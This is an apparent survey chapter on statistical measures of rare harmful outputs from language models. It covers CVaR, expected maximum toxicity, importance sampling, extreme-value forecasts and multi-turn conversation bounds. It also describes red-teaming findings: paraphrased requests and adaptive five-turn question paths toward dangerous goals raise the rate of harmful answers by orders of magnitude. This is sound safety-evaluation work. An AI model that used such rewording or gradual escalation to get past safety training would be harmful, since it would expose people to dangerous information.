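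Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the average of all scores at or above VaR. This works when scores are continuous, but it can fail badly when many are tied. Model B's VaR at 90% is 0, and every answer scores at least 0, so the simple definition averages all 20 answers and gives 0.1. This is the mean, which hides the two very harmful answers. Averaging only the scores strictly above VaR gives 1 for model B at 80%, which is too high because it leaves out the two zeros that belong to the worst fifth. Rockafellar and Uryasev's definition counts only as many of the tied answers as are needed to fill the worst share.

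There is another way to calculate CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev first developed in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\eta,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

CVaR is the lowest total that any cutoff η can give in the following calculation. We measure how far each score exceeds η, counting scores below η as zero, then average this excess over all answers, divide by 1 − α, and add η. The total is larger than necessary if the cutoff is so low that many ordinary answers add to the excess, or so high that η itself makes the total large. VaR is one of the cutoffs that give the lowest total.

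For model B at the 90% level, 10% of answers exceed a cutoff of 0.4, each by 0.6. The excess averages 0.06 over all answers, so the formula gives 0.4 + 0.06/0.1 = 1. Any cutoff from 0 to 1 gives the same total, and any other cutoff gives a higher one. The online notebook *stochastic risk measures* presents this formula as equivalent to the average of scores at or above VaR, but for model B the formula gives 1 and that average is 0.1.

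This formula suits training because it doesn't require finding VaR first. CVaR is never lower than VaR, so a limit on CVaR limits VaR too. If a model's CVaR at 95% is no higher than τ, at most 5% of its answers can score above τ.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exceedance rate above 0.5 | 0% | 10% |
| VaR at 90% | 0.1 | 0 |
| VaR at 95% | 0.1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 80% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
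| CVaR at 90% | 0.1 | 1 |

Like the mean, CVaR depends on the distances between scores. Taking the square root of every score keeps the answers in the same order and replaces VaR and the threshold with their square roots, but it can change which of two models has the higher CVaR.

### Expected maximum toxicity

People often sample several answers to the same prompt, and some measures group the scores that way. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) took 25 continuations of each prompt, kept the highest toxicity score, and averaged these maxima over the prompts. This is expected maximum toxicity, a relative of the lowest harmlessness score per conversation that Ganguli and colleagues recorded:

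$$\mathrm{EMT}_k = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} Z(x, y_j)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₖ are *k* answers to it. Toxicity probability, a companion measure, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the *k* answers scores 0.5 or more.

Grouping costs by prompt shows how failures are spread across prompts, which pooling hides. In the earlier example of two models with identical pools of 16 costs, the average of the four per-prompt maxima is −0.75 for the model that fails on one prompt and 8 for the model that fails on all four.

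*Aya Model* (2024), a report on an open multilingual model, notes that both measures increase with the number of answers sampled. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 1, as model B's do, and otherwise scores 0, the expected maximum is 0.41 for five answers and 0.93 for 25. Results with different values of *k* are therefore not comparable.

Tail measures can also make toxic output seem more common than it is. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, all five models had a probability near or above 0.5 of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries on non-toxic prompts. If every prompt were equally risky, a model would reach 0.5 with toxic continuations in only 2.7% of samples.

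### Spectral risk measures and stochastic dominance

The mean and CVaR belong to the same family. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles, as *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* explains:

$$\rho_\phi(Z) = \int_0^1 Q_Z(q)\,\phi(q)\,dq$$

*Q*(*q*) is the quantile at level *q*, and φ is a set of weights that are never negative, never decrease as *q* rises, and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean. Weights that are zero below α and 1/(1 − α) above it give CVaR. VaR doesn't belong to the family because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones.

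The expected maximum of *k* independent draws from one distribution is a spectral risk measure, with weights φ(*q*) = *kq*^(*k*−1). The number of answers sampled therefore determines how much weight the tail gets. The worst 5% of scores get about 23% of the weight with five draws and about 72% with 25.

First-order stochastic dominance avoids choosing weights. In terms of harm, a trained model improves on a reference model in this sense if its score is no higher at any quantile:

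$$Q_{\text{trained}}(q) \le Q_{\text{reference}}(q) \quad \text{for every } q \in [0,1]$$

Equivalently, the trained model's exceedance rate is no higher at any threshold. If this holds, the model also does at least as well on every spectral risk measure, because the weights in these measures are never negative.

Many pairs of models can't be ranked this way. Model B could have a lower score than model A at the first 90% of quantiles and a higher score at the last 10%, so neither is better at every quantile. Qwen-3.5-4B before and after safety fine-tuning is one such pair, since its median score fell while its 95th percentile rose.

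To get a number in such cases, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* adds up the gaps in one direction only:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{reference}}(q) - Q_{\text{trained}}(q),\, 0\big)\,dq$$

With model A as the reference and model B as the trained model, this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the opposite direction it is 0.1 × 0.9, also 0.09. The two totals differ by the difference between the means, so they match whenever the means are equal. A positive total in one direction therefore doesn't establish dominance. Model B gets 0.09 for its improvements over model A even though its worst answers are ten times as harmful.

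### How many answers each measure needs

Twenty answers are far too few to estimate any of these well. Model B's exceedance rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. Model A had no answers above 0.5, but its interval runs from 0% to about 17%, so the data don't rule out that A fails more often than B.

Estimating a true exceedance rate of *p* with a standard error of one-tenth of *p* takes about 100(1 − *p*)/*p* independent answers. That is 900 answers for a rate of 10%, 9,900 for 1% and nearly 100,000 for 0.1%.

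A rough upper bound on VaR takes fewer answers than a precise estimate. With 59 independent answers, there is a 95% chance that the highest score is at least the true 95% quantile. Reaching the same 95% chance takes 299 answers for the 99% quantile and 2,995 for the 99.9% quantile. The bound may be much too high, though, because the highest score can be far above the quantile.

CVaR at level α uses only the worst 1 − α share of the sample, so getting 100 answers in the tail takes 2,000 answers at 95% and 10,000 at 99%. If the scores have no upper limit, even 100 tail answers may be too few, since one extreme score can dominate their average. With 20 answers, CVaR at both 95% and 99% is the single worst score. More generally, Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that for any finite set of outcomes, VaR and CVaR both equal the maximum once the level is close enough to 1.

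### Boxplots of a small model before and after training

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, used boxplots to compare four versions of OPT-350M, a small open model from Meta: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and one with SFT followed by DPO. SFT trains a model to imitate preferred answers, while DPO trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

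Pant gave each version 50 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data that contained "kill", "murder" or "rape", and an open reward model scored the answers. Higher rewards were better, and Pant counted a reward below −3 as harmful. With the signs reversed, the results are:

| Version | Mean harm score | Answers scoring above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.60 | 58% |
| SFT | 3.52 | 52% |
| DPO | 3.58 | 64% |
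| SFT, then DPO | 3.68 | 56% |

According to Pant, the base model's boxplot had the widest spread and the worst median, while both versions with SFT had narrower spreads and better medians. Pant takes the narrower spread of the combined version as a sign of more reliable alignment. But its more consistent scores don't clearly make it safer, because it had the highest mean harm score of the four versions and more than half of its answers were still above the harm threshold.

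Some of the base model's spread came from several answers that were empty, incomplete or irrelevant, which the reward model tends to score very poorly even though a blank answer is harmless. Training the model to write complete sentences would therefore be enough to narrow the box. The differences in the table are also small. SFT lowered harmful answers from 29 to 26 out of 50.

### Expected maximum toxicity across training stages

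*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tracked three Pythia models and Llama-7B through RLHF on Anthropic's general-purpose preference data and found almost no change in their worst answers. At each stage, the models continued about 1,200 sentences known to draw out toxic text, five times each, and Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity.

Expected maximum toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell again after reinforcement learning or DPO. The net change was negligible and probably within the margin of error. Li and colleagues traced the rise and fall to the training data, in which 5.7% of the answers people preferred scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Fine-tuning taught the models to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. Training on pairs of answers then pushed the models away from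 the more toxic answer in each pair.

This is now mostly of historical interest, because the largest model had about 7 billion parameters and the preference data was not specially designed to reduce toxicity. It also covers only a mild part of the tail. An answer that appears once in a thousand tries will usually not appear in five samples per prompt. Toxicity scores also measure offensive language better than dangerous instructions.

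Perspective API, which scored these results, will end service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, researchers will have to measure a new model's expected maximum toxicity with a different classifier, so the result won't be directly comparable with the published figures.

### Ranking models by their worst 5% of prompts

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) compared models mainly by CVaR at 95%. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, with one answer per prompt. Three language-model judges rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims.

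For each of these four dimensions, a formula combines the three judges' ratings into a number *h* from 0 to 1, giving extra weight to the most severe judge. The total for an answer, its cumulative log-risk, is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{4} -\log(1 - h_i + 10^{-6})$$

The logarithm stretches the top of the scale, so a dimension rated 0.9 adds 2.3 to the total and one rated 0.99 adds 4.6. Each model's CVaR is the average of *L* over its worst 46 or so prompts.

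| Model | Rank by mean | Mean log-risk | Rank by CVaR | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0.158 | 1 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 0.449 | 3 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 0.463 | 2 | 3.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0.560 | 4 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5 | 0.589 | 5 | 3.895 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0.748 | 6 | 4.519 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 | 1.209 | 7 | 5.286 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 8 | 1.296 | 8 | 5.735 |
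| Mistral Large | 9 | 1.322 | 9 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 1.968 | 10 | 7.934 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | 2.154 | 11 | 8.397 |

In the table from Abhishek and colleagues, whenever two models' CVaRs differ by a factor of two or more, their means differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The table therefore doesn't support their conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails. Ranking the models by mean or by CVaR gives the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap ranks, and the confidence intervals of those two models overlap on both measures.

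The paper also says that the models are further apart in CVaR than in the mean. This is true of the absolute differences, but the ratio between the worst and best models is larger for the mean. The worst model's mean is about 13.6 times the best model's, while its CVaR is about five times as high.

The models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth by both mean and CVaR, and the 95% interval for the difference between their CVaRs (−0.229 to 1.250) includes zero. An appendix nevertheless uses them as an example of a decision that changes when CVaR replaces the mean.

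The choice of judges affected the ranking of models more than the choice between mean and CVaR. Removing either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel reversed three pairs of models in the CVaR ranking, while switching from the mean to CVaR reversed one pair. Both judges were also among the models tested.

Another difficulty is that Abhishek and colleagues describe the scores as meaningful for ordering answers, but CVaR averages them, so it also depends on the distances between them. A dimension with the maximum rating of 1 adds 13.8 to an answer's log-risk, three times as much as one rated 0.99. The 13.8 comes entirely from the constant 10⁻⁶, which is included to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A smaller constant would give the same answer a higher log-risk.

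CVaR is still informative alongside the mean. The worst 5% of prompts account for just over half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk, but only about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. Fixing a few dozen prompts would therefore remove most of Claude's measured harm but not most of Llama's.

The mean and the tail also rank the kinds of harm differently. Unreliable claims have the highest mean of the four dimensions in all 11 models, but bias has the highest CVaR in nine of them, which suggests that biased answers are less common but more extreme. Part of this difference may come from the scoring formulas. The bias formula multiplies the score by up to 1.5 when the bias is explicit or affects people who belong to several groups at once, while the formula for unreliable claims has no such multiplier.

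## How can a harmful answer be measured when it almost never appears?

### What a clean test proves

A well-aligned model can answer a dangerous prompt thousands of times without one harmful answer, and then every tail measure computed from the sample looks perfect. A clean test still limits how common harmful answers can be. If each answer is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* answers are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

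$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model gives n independent answers to a prompt and none is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a harmful answer is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. After 10,000 harmless answers, the true probability could still be 3 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million harmless answers to the same prompt.

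*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval. It leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper limit after a clean run is a little higher, at about 3.7/*n*. Its lower limit after a clean run is always zero, so such a run can't distinguish a model that never gives the harmful answer from one that gives it once in 100,000 tries.

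Plain sampling can also overstate a rare risk. Suppose the true probability is one in 10,000 and the tester samples 500 answers. About 95% of such tests find no harmful answers and give an estimate of zero. The rest find at least one, which gives an estimate of at least one in 500, or 20 times the true probability.

The bound also applies only to the tested prompt and sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

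### Ten thousand answers to each prompt

The earlier comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B is part of a larger experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The experiment tested five open, safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. None contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round safety training. Each model answered every request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, giving more than 3 million answers per model. The benchmark's judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the study counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

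| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one greedy answer per request, the best four models look almost the same, each giving harmful answers to between one and five requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B had given harmful answers to about four times as many requests as Olmo-3-7B.

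A few samples mostly catch the riskiest requests, while taking more also catches requests with tiny risks. This explains how the ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B could reverse as the number of samples grew. Qwen probably had more requests with a substantial risk and Llama more with a very small one. Which model is safer therefore depends on how often people will ask.

The right-hand column shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not the rate of harmful answers. A request that drew one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as one that drew 5,000. The column is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would mark about 63% of requests as having drawn a harmful answer.

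### How importance sampling works

Sampling ten thousand answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, and is still too few for risks far below one in 10,000. Importance sampling, an established technique for estimating rare events, gets more information from each answer. The tester samples from a proposal model, here a version of the target model that refuses less and so gives harmful answers much more often. The tester then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

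Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the target model gives answer *y* to a fixed prompt, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Query risk is the total probability of all harmful answers under the target, and multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*y*) leaves it unchanged:

$$Q = \sum_y p(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)$$

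The right-hand side is an average over answers from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw *k* answers from the proposal and compute

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

The tester weights each harmful answer by *p*/*q*, its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal is a thousand times as likely as the target to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth. The tester can calculate these weights because a language model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

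The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repeated tests is exactly *Q*. This holds as long as the proposal has some chance of giving every harmful answer that the target can give. But a single estimate can still be far from *Q*, depending on the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q}) = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_y \frac{p(y)^2\,h(y)}{q(y)} - Q^2\right)$$

The variance becomes very large if the proposal almost never gives a harmful answer that the target does sometimes give, because *q*(*y*) is then tiny compared with *p*(*y*)². For example, suppose the target has two possible harmful answers, each with a probability of 0.00005, so the true query risk is 0.0001. Two proposals both give harmful answers about half the time:

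| Answer | Target | Proposal 1 | Weight | Proposal 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 50 |
| Harmless answers | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not needed | 0.499999 | not needed |

With proposal 1, about 50 of 100 sampled answers are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its standard error is 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. Plain sampling would need about a million answers to be that precise.

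With proposal 2, nearly every test of 100 answers contains about 50 copies of answer A and none of answer B, which gives an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true risk. About one test in 10,000 includes answer B, and its estimate is then about 0.5, or 5,000 times too high. The average over all tests is still right, but getting a standard error of a tenth of the true value would take about 25 million answers, so this proposal is much worse than plain sampling.

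*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimator collapse even though harmful answers appear more often. Under-coverage is hard to notice from the data. A tester using proposal 2 would see dozens of harmful answers and very consistent results across tests, with no sign that half the risk was missing.

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in proportion to their probabilities under the target. Every weight would then equal *Q*, so one sample would be enough to measure it. Testers generally can't sample from that ideal model, so they look for an approximation.

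### How much sampling it saves

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, importance sampling gave about the same estimates as 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The study also tested the method on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. In these tests, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

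The evidence is weakest for the smallest risks. Even 10,000 plain samples give an imprecise rate. If ten of the answers are harmful, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out requests that produced no harmful answer in those 10,000 tries. Some of the study's estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, are far below what plain sampling could check. Under-coverage would make such estimates too low, so they are better read as "very rare" than as precise probabilities.

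The method also requires access to the target model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to test most commercial models. The experiments covered only single-turn requests to fairly small models that don't write out their reasoning before answering.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, which removes the risk of choosing a bad proposal model. The method periodically shifts more of the sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to become harmful. It still requires access to the model's internal representations.

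Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on query risk instead of an estimate. They search for distinct harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. The sum can't exceed the true query risk, because any harmful answers they miss could only increase it. On one dangerous prompt, their search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million for Llama-3.2-3B at a temperature of 1.0, using a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an interval from 0 to 5.2%.

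The lower and upper bounds still differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The experiment also used a short list of keywords to identify harmful answers, so the guarantee covers only whether those words appear, not whether the answer would help anyone. This kind of lower bound can prove that a model can fail, but it can't show that failures are rare.

### Rewording the same request

A query risk applies only to one exact wording. To see how much wording matters, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used xAI's Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each StrongREJECT request. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four of the 313 requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. The paraphrases were other ways a user might ask the same thing, not jailbreaks.

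Many paraphrases changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about one in 8 million to 28%.

The very low starting figures may be unreliable, but plain sampling confirmed the pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, the study took 100 fresh answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk:

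| Model | At least one harmful answer, original wording | At least one harmful answer, worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A user who tries a few phrasings may get a harmful answer much sooner than one who repeats the same one. We also learn little about a topic from 10,000 harmless answers to one wording. Spreading a fixed number of samples over many wordings better shows what users will encounter, although the estimate for each wording is less precise.

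### Forecasting the riskiest query

A developer wants to know about queries that nobody has tested yet. Suppose future queries are independent draws from the same distribution as the test queries, and *F*(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ. The chance that at least one of *n* future queries has a higher risk is

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\max_{1\le i\le n} Q_i > \tau\Big) = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

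If one query in a thousand has a more than 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, a random sample of 5,000 queries has a 99.3% chance of including at least one such query.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimated *F* from a random 30% of its paraphrases and predicted the worst risk among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because the split appears to have treated each paraphrase as a separate query, which would put paraphrases of nearly every original request on both sides. The approach also can't forecast a risk higher than the highest among its test queries. If none has a risk above τ, the estimated *F*(τ) is 1 and the forecast chance of exceeding τ is zero, however large *n* is.

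Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get past that limit by extrapolating. They look for the risk that only one query in *n* exceeds, and use it as the forecast of the worst risk among *n* queries. First they convert each query's risk *Q* into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log Q)$$

The score rises with the risk. It is −2.63 for a risk of one in a million, −1.53 for a risk of 1%, and 0.37 for a risk of 50%.

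They then turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel type. Far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is then a straight line:

$$\log \mathbb{P}(\psi_i > \psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

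Setting that share to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

(The paper prints this last line with the sign of *b* reversed.) Converting the score back into a risk gives the scaling relation:

$$-\log Q(n) = \left(e^{b} n\right)^{1/a}$$

Because *a* is negative, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks as a power of the number of queries, so the worst risk rises. Suppose *a* is −5 and the worst risk among 1,000 queries is one in a million. The forecast is then about 0.4% for 100,000 queries and about 11% for 10 million. Every query in a small test can therefore look safe even when the forecast risk at a larger scale is serious.

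The group fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to make a forecast. This makes good use of the tail, but one or two unusual queries among those ten can change the forecast a lot.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They made these forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much compute, so they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence per topic, which takes a single pass through the model.

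The main measure of accuracy is the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. The group compared its method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest ten.

| Forecast | Error, extreme value method | Error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a high risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
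| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst risk, as were 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average is high because some forecasts were very wrong. If the average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or more than 3,000-fold.

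For safety, it matters whether forecasts are too low or too high. The extreme value method underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer using the extreme value method would therefore be too cautious more often than too confident.

The probability of one fixed sentence is also a poor substitute for query risk, since a model can express the same instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring query risk. The group sampled 100 answers per query, or 500 for some topics, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword for that topic. Forecasts of the riskiest query's risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether that risk would exceed 50%. However, these risks were large enough to show up in a few hundred samples, which leaves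 less room for errors of several powers of ten. Importance sampling could improve the estimates of smaller risks that the forecasts start from, and both research groups suggest combining the two methods.

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, by at most about a thousandfold, and not what people ask. Real users discover new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts after seeing what works. The paraphrase results show how much even harmless changes in wording can matter. If a test set contains only formally worded questions and users write casually, the line may describe the wrong tail, and adding more formal questions won't fix it. The group suggests drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, which helps with ordinary users more than with attackers.

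### Bounds for whole conversations

Harmful information can also emerge over several turns, none of which looks dangerous by itself. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, presented at ICLR 2026, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that a random five-turn conversation contains at least one catastrophic answer, meaning one that reveals a particular piece of dangerous information.

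The conversations come from 68 scenarios in HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark: 28 about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario, the group generated 100 questions related to the dangerous goal but less harmful than asking for it directly. It then linked questions with similar meanings into a graph and defined four ways of drawing a conversation from it:

- random questions, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak added in front
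- a path through linked questions
- a path that has to end on a question close to the dangerous goal
- an adaptive path that tends to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal

One hundred questions can form about 9 billion five-question sequences without repeats. The group sampled 50 conversations for each scenario and method, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and computed 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals. Fifty can be enough for a valid interval because the interval's width depends on how many conversations are sampled, not on how many are possible. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds across scenarios for two of the four methods.

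| Model | Chemical and biological, linked path | Chemical and biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, linked path | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.1–10.6% | 0.5–13.7% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2–29.1% | 10.1–33.7% | 22.9–50.8% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.6–35.9% | 14.6–40.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
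| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.1–49.8% | 21.2–48.8% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 31.8–60.7% | 45.2–73.5% | 40.3–69.1% | 56.5–83.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest result, with a median interval of 72.1% to 93.5% on cybercrime when tested with random questions and jailbreaks. The researchers attribute Nova Premier's low figures largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content. Amazon makes Nova, employs three of the six authors and supported the work with a research gift. All six models are now outdated.

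Every conversation behind these percentages consists of questions chosen to lead towards a dangerous goal, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary users get catastrophic answers. The guarantee covers only the distribution that the group defined. A different set of questions, or a cleverer attacker, would give a different probability.

Showing that a model is dangerous takes far fewer conversations than showing that it is safe. In the median cybercrime scenario with the adaptive method, Nova Premier gave no catastrophic answer in 50 conversations, the best possible result, but the upper bound on its rate of catastrophic answers is still 7.1%. Getting that bound below 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations per scenario with no catastrophic answers. For DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, 50 conversations are plenty to show a serious problem.

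Wang and colleagues also compared their bounds with the share of catastrophic answers when they asked the same questions one at a time. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower bound for conversations was more than five percentage points above the single-question rate in 157 of 160 combinations of scenario and method. Part of that gap arises because a conversation gives the model five chances to fail. Compared with a fixed set of five-turn attacks, the lower bound was that much higher in only 22 of the 160 combinations. But earlier turns also seem to matter. They found cases where a model refused a harmful question by itself but answered it after unrelated questions, or gave a more dangerous answer because the conversation had made the goal clearer.

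In a test on one scenario, longer conversations generally raised the bounds on the probability of a harmful answer for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude, so a five-turn result doesn't apply to fifty turns. A simple way to cover longer conversations is to set a lower bound on the probability that each turn is safe, then multiply the bounds. If every turn is at least 99% likely to be safe, whatever came before, a five-turn conversation is at least 95% likely to be safe, but for 100 turns the guarantee falls to 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this exponential decline by grouping similar parts of a conversation and modelling how the safety margin changes from turn to turn. In its experiments on six models, the measured safety was higher than the certified bounds.

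## How does training against the worst share of outputs work?

Ordinary RLHF raises the average reward, and Safe RLHF adds a limit on the average cost. A developer who cares most about the worst answers can change the training objective to give those answers more weight.

### Risk-averse RLHF

The most direct way is to train only on the worst answers. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, did this with a small change to ordinary RLHF. Each iteration has four steps:

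1. The current model writes one answer to each of *B* prompts.
2. A fixed reward model scores every answer.
3. The algorithm ranks the answers and keeps the *n* worst.
4. It updates the model on those *n* answers only, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Without step 3, this is ordinary RLHF. Sorting a batch takes almost no computing time, but generating answers that the update ignores uses more.

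The aim is to improve CVaR, the average score among some worst share *s* of answers. Training starts with the full batch, though, and *n* shrinks gradually. Between iterations *i*₀ and *i*₁, the number of answers kept in iteration *i* is

$$n_i = \left\lceil B \cdot \max\left(s,\ 1 - (1-s)\,\frac{i-i_0}{i_1-i_0}\right)\right\rceil$$

In one experiment on film reviews, each batch had 128 answers, the target share was 40% and the run lasted 194 iterations. The update used all 128 answers for the first 30 iterations, then steadily fewer until iteration 185, and only the worst 52 for the last ten iterations. On average, it used about 73% of each batch, so most of the training used a much larger share than the 40% target.

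Training follows this schedule because a model can't easily learn to succeed from failures alone. In the standard gradient for CVaR, the multiplier on each kept answer is its reward minus the cutoff for the worst share. This multiplier is never positive, so the update makes bad answers less likely without directly making good ones more likely. If all the worst answers have the same score, the multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start with a model already trained on positive or non-toxic text, and first train it on full batches, which also include difficult prompts with acceptable answers. They later shrink the batch to concentrate training on the hard cases.

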